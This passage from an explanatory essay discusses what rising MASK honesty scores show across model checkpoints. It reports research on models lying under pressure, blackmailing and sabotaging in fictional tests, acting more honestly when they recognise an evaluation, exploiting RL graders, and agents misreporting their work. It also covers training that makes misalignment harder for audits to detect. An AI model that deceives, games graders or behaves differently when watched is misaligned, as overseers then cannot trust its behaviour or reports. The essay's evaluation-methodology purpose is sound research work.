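| Parameters | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Honest / (honest + lie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 84.6% | 51% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 73.1% | 49% |
| 3 billion | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 66.2% | 48% |
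| 7 billion | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 61.0% | 43% |
| 14 billion | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 52.3% | 36% |
| 32 billion | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 56.1% | 40% |
| 72 billion | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 50.8% | 32% |

As the Qwen models grow to three billion parameters, honest answers and lies both become more common and "neither" becomes less common. Growing knowledge would produce that pattern, so the 18-point fall in the honesty score over this range is weak evidence of a change in honesty. Beyond three billion, lies rise by another 15 points while honest answers fall by 7.5. New beliefs alone can't explain the fall in honest answers, because a new belief moves a scenario out of "neither" without reducing the number of honest answers, so the larger models do seem to lie more readily under pressure.

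The fairest way to compare two checkpoints is to use only the scenarios in which both had a consistent belief. In the example with 50% and 90%, that leaves at most 250 of 500 scenarios, and a half-width of about 4.5 points if 13% of the verdicts change. One of MASK's six scenario types provides another check. Its prompts supply the fact and it has no belief questions, so learning more facts shouldn't affect the score. If the score falls in the other five types but holds steady in this one, growing knowledge is a likely cause. But the held-out set has only about 135 of these scenarios, so a change of less than six points would be hard to tell from noise.

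The effect should be largest during pre-training, when a model acquires most of its knowledge. Later training can push the score the other way. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers than five other Claude models on four tests of factual knowledge, mainly because it declined to answer when it was unsure. Declining when unsure is good behaviour, but on MASK a model that declines the neutral questions has no recorded belief, so its false statements under pressure no longer count as lies. A tester who sees a score rise should check whether the share of "no belief" results also rose.

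### Training on the test

A model can score well on the 1,000 public MASK scenarios because its developer trained it on them, perhaps by accident, since public test data often ends up in training data. The 500 held-out scenarios are meant to reveal this, because a model that has only learned the public ones will do worse on the held-out ones. At a score of 85%, the gap between the two scores has to be about 3.8 points before it exceeds noise, so a small amount of memorization would go unnoticed.

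Outsiders can't always make this comparison. Anthropic ran MASK on Claude Opus 4.8 using only the public scenarios.

A milder version of the problem is to choose a method's settings on some of the scenarios and then include those scenarios in the final score. Góral and colleagues tuned their method on a quarter of MASK and reported results for the whole benchmark. This probably inflated their results a little but can't explain most of the improvement. If the 17.2-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B had come entirely from the tuning quarter, the score on that quarter would have had to rise by about 69 points.

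Held-out scenarios are much less useful when a developer trains on new scenarios of the same kind, because MASK's public and held-out sets are so alike. If a developer wrote ten thousand similar pressure prompts and trained a model to respond honestly to them, its scores on both sets would probably rise. Those increases would not show whether the model was also more honest in situations that look nothing like MASK, and the best evidence on that question concerns a different behaviour.

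*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. Each test gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

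Training on situations so close to these tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour on them, but did not reduce it in a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

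In another data set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted. Training on this set brought the misbehaviour rate down to about 1%, roughly matching the largest set of test-like transcripts with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did best overall in an older version of the audits. So, depending on what the training data taught, a rising score can reflect a broad change even when the developer was targeting the behaviour the test measures.

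These experiments concern blackmail and sabotage in Anthropic's own models, and honesty training might generalize better or worse. Either way, researchers can check how well it generalizes by testing both checkpoints on tasks that differ in form from the training data. For a model trained on short pressure prompts, those could be DecepEval's long agent tasks. If the MASK score rises by ten points and the deception rate on the agent tasks doesn't change, the model has probably become more honest only on prompts like the ones it was trained on.

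Anthropic also describes a case in which results on two very different tests changed together. It found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty, and it left that training out for Opus 4.8. The new model scored higher than Opus 4.7 on MASK and did not repeat its predecessor's misconduct in Vending-Bench, a simulated business. It was also easier to scam and earned less money. Much else changed between the two models, so something else may have raised the MASK score, but agreement between such different tests is better evidence of a general change than either result alone.

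### Recognizing the test

A model might also behave honestly because it suspects it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If this awareness grows during training, it could raise the honesty scores of later checkpoints without changing how they treat real users. Ren and colleagues tried to make their scenarios realistic, partly by avoiding stock names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company".

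*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured this awareness at four stages in the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse responses. The final "Think" version reasons before it answers. The researchers gave each version 1,000 MASK prompts, three times each. GPT-5.4 rated every response from 0 (no sign that the model thought it was being tested) to 3 (the model adapted its behaviour to the test). The table shows how often the rating was above 0.

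| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The larger model's rise from 3.4% to 6.1% is beyond sampling noise even if the three responses to each prompt were always alike (2.9 standard errors). The smaller model's dip after SFT might be within sampling noise. But nearly all of these ratings are 1, which means weak or ambiguous signs of awareness. Clear cases made up 0.13% of the larger Think model's responses. If awareness affects behaviour only when a model writes about it, it would be unlikely to change a MASK score by more than a few points.

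A model may recognize a test without writing anything about it, so Heidari and colleagues also looked for a direction in the models' internal activations that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. They found one in all six models they studied, including Olmo's base versions, and in Olmo it separated the two kinds of prompt better after SFT. This signal hardly predicted which MASK prompts would lead a model to mention a test (the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19). It's also unclear how much of the signal is awareness, because MASK prompts differ from ordinary chats in many other ways. The study shows that awareness can change between checkpoints of one model, but it doesn't show that the change affects a MASK score, because it did not score honesty. Heidari and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chaudhary and colleagues in which awareness appeared to grow with model size.

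In the most direct experiment on behaviour, Anthropic researchers suppressed three internal directions related to evaluation awareness in an earlier snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8, then ran 200 scenarios from the company's behavioural audits. Unprompted deception and important omissions both increased. In the scenarios that changed most, the model often noticed a problem in its reasoning and then left it out of its response. Anthropic tentatively concludes that evaluation awareness may make the model modestly more honest.

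This conclusion is tentative for good reason. Suppressing unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased misbehaviour, though by less. All the interventions made the model's output worse in general, and a confused model may omit things for reasons other than deception. The 200 scenarios also included an unusually high share in which the model mentions being tested. The experiment makes it plausible that test awareness raises honesty scores, but it doesn't give an effect size that could be subtracted from a MASK result.

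Training can also encourage a model to think about graders without saying so. In about 5% of the reinforcement learning episodes it sampled, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. The method is new, and Anthropic doesn't trust the exact figure. In about 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be exploiting the grader.

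A simpler experiment needs no access to activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that outputs a particular marker depending on whether a prompt looks like an evaluation. A note in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero. A note that the model was in deployment reduced it much less, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested.

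A tester could run each MASK scenario with and without the "not an evaluation" note on both checkpoints. Suppose the results are:

| | Without the note | With the note | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| New checkpoint | 90% | 82% | 8 points |

The score rose by ten points on the ordinary test but by only four when the model was told that it wasn't being tested. With 500 scenarios and 13% of verdicts changing in each comparison, the six-point difference between these rises has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so awareness of being tested probably accounts for part of the ten-point rise. Equal rises would be less informative, because the model might not have believed what it was told.

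### How well the score tracks lying

All of this assumes that MASK's verdicts correspond to lies. The main evidence for this is the earlier finding from Ren and colleagues that, leaving out evasions, GPT-4o's own reports of whether it had lied agreed with 83.6% of the verdicts.

GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of all scenarios and was honest in 21.8%, so lies make up 67% of the cases in this comparison. If it had confessed every time, it would have agreed with MASK 67% of the time. The actual agreement is about halfway between that baseline and 100%. GPT-4o's confessions do contain information about which of its responses were lies, but many individual verdicts could still be wrong.

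The check also covers only one model at one point in its training, so it can't show whether the agreement would hold for later checkpoints, which is necessary for comparing scores across them. A model that has learned to deny its lies would agree with the verdicts less often even if every verdict were right, and one that has learned to apologize whenever a user questions it would confess to lies it never told. A developer who wants to use self-reports should collect them from every checkpoint and include some scenarios in which people have confirmed that the model told the truth.

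As a second piece of evidence, Ren and colleagues estimated how much each model values honesty by having it choose between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash intact or falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for the honest outcomes lied less on MASK, with a correlation of −0.52 when scenarios without a belief are included. This is a comparison between models, based on 20 outcomes about honesty, and a model's stated preferences may also result from training it to sound honest.

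Attempts to make models more honest also raise the score. Instructing the models to be honest and truthful raised it by 12.2 points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 for Llama 2 13B. Retraining the same models to make their internal activations more like those of a model instructed to be honest raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Because evasions count in a model's favour, some of these gains may come from evasions rather than honest answers.

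*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* presents the strongest evidence against MASK's individual verdicts. The researchers gave a language model the entire transcript, including the system prompt, and asked whether the tested model had lied. The answers agreed poorly with MASK's verdicts, and when the researchers read the transcripts themselves, they often agreed with the language model. One likely reason is that MASK checks only one proposition per scenario and misses any other lies.

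The lies a benchmark doesn't check matter little for a comparison if they stay in proportion to the ones it does. But training could change the proportion, for example by teaching a model to get the central fact right and be careless with the rest. To check for this, a tester can have people mark every false claim in a few hundred transcripts from each checkpoint, without telling them which checkpoint produced each transcript. If lies about the central fact became rarer and other lies didn't, the score exaggerates the improvement.

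### From a score to everyday use

It takes several inferences to conclude from a higher score that users get more honest answers. To generalise from one measured score to the model's behaviour on MASK-like scenarios, a tester needs enough independent scenarios, an unchanged scoring rule and a grader whose errors have not drifted. To call the change greater honesty on those scenarios, the tester also has to rule out that the score rose because the model evaded questions, had no belief about the answer or recognised the test.

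Honesty can improve unevenly even within MASK, so extending the result to other kinds of pressure requires testing them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports the largest gains for well-known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller gains for scenarios that push the model to invent statistics. A developer whose checkpoint gained ten points overall should therefore check all six MASK scenario types before calling the gain general.

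Different tests can also rank the same models differently. On MASK, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 about as honest as Opus 4.5 and less honest than Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether models go along with false assumptions in a user's question, Opus 4.8 did best, ahead of Mythos Preview. When Anthropic gave the models a human persona and had a user ask whether they were human, Opus 4.8 admitted to being an AI in 97% of cases. That was more often than Opus 4.5 but, as on MASK, slightly behind Mythos Preview, which always admitted it.

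*Lies We Can See* (2026) compared MASK scores with success at deception in a game. Twelve models that process both images and text took turns as an imposter who has to fool the other players. Models with higher MASK scores did not win significantly less often, and the paper does not claim that MASK predicts the results. But this isn't good evidence that the two are unrelated, because with twelve models a test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about 38% of the time. Winning also depends on skill, not just willingness to deceive. And players expect deception in such a game, so an honest model could play the imposter without misleading anyone about the real world.

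The last inference, from benchmark scores to deployed use, depends on how often each kind of situation comes up. Suppose pressure like MASK's occurs in one conversation in 1,000, and training lowers the lie rate in those conversations from 35% to 25%. That prevents one lie per 10,000 conversations overall. Suppose the model also misreports its own work in 0.50% of conversations, and the same training raises this to 0.52%, adding two lies per 10,000. Users would then encounter one more lie per 10,000 conversations from the checkpoint with the better honesty score.

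Nobody can calculate such a balance from benchmark results alone. A developer would have to sample real conversations, with privacy safeguards, and have people check the model's claims. Neutral questions to the same checkpoint could then show which of the false claims it believed. Since the conversations were real, recognizing a test could not have made the model more honest in most of them. But people would have to check about 19,000 conversations to measure a lie rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points. They would need far fewer in areas where lies are more common or easier to verify, such as coding agents' reports on finished work, which people can compare with the files the agents left behind.
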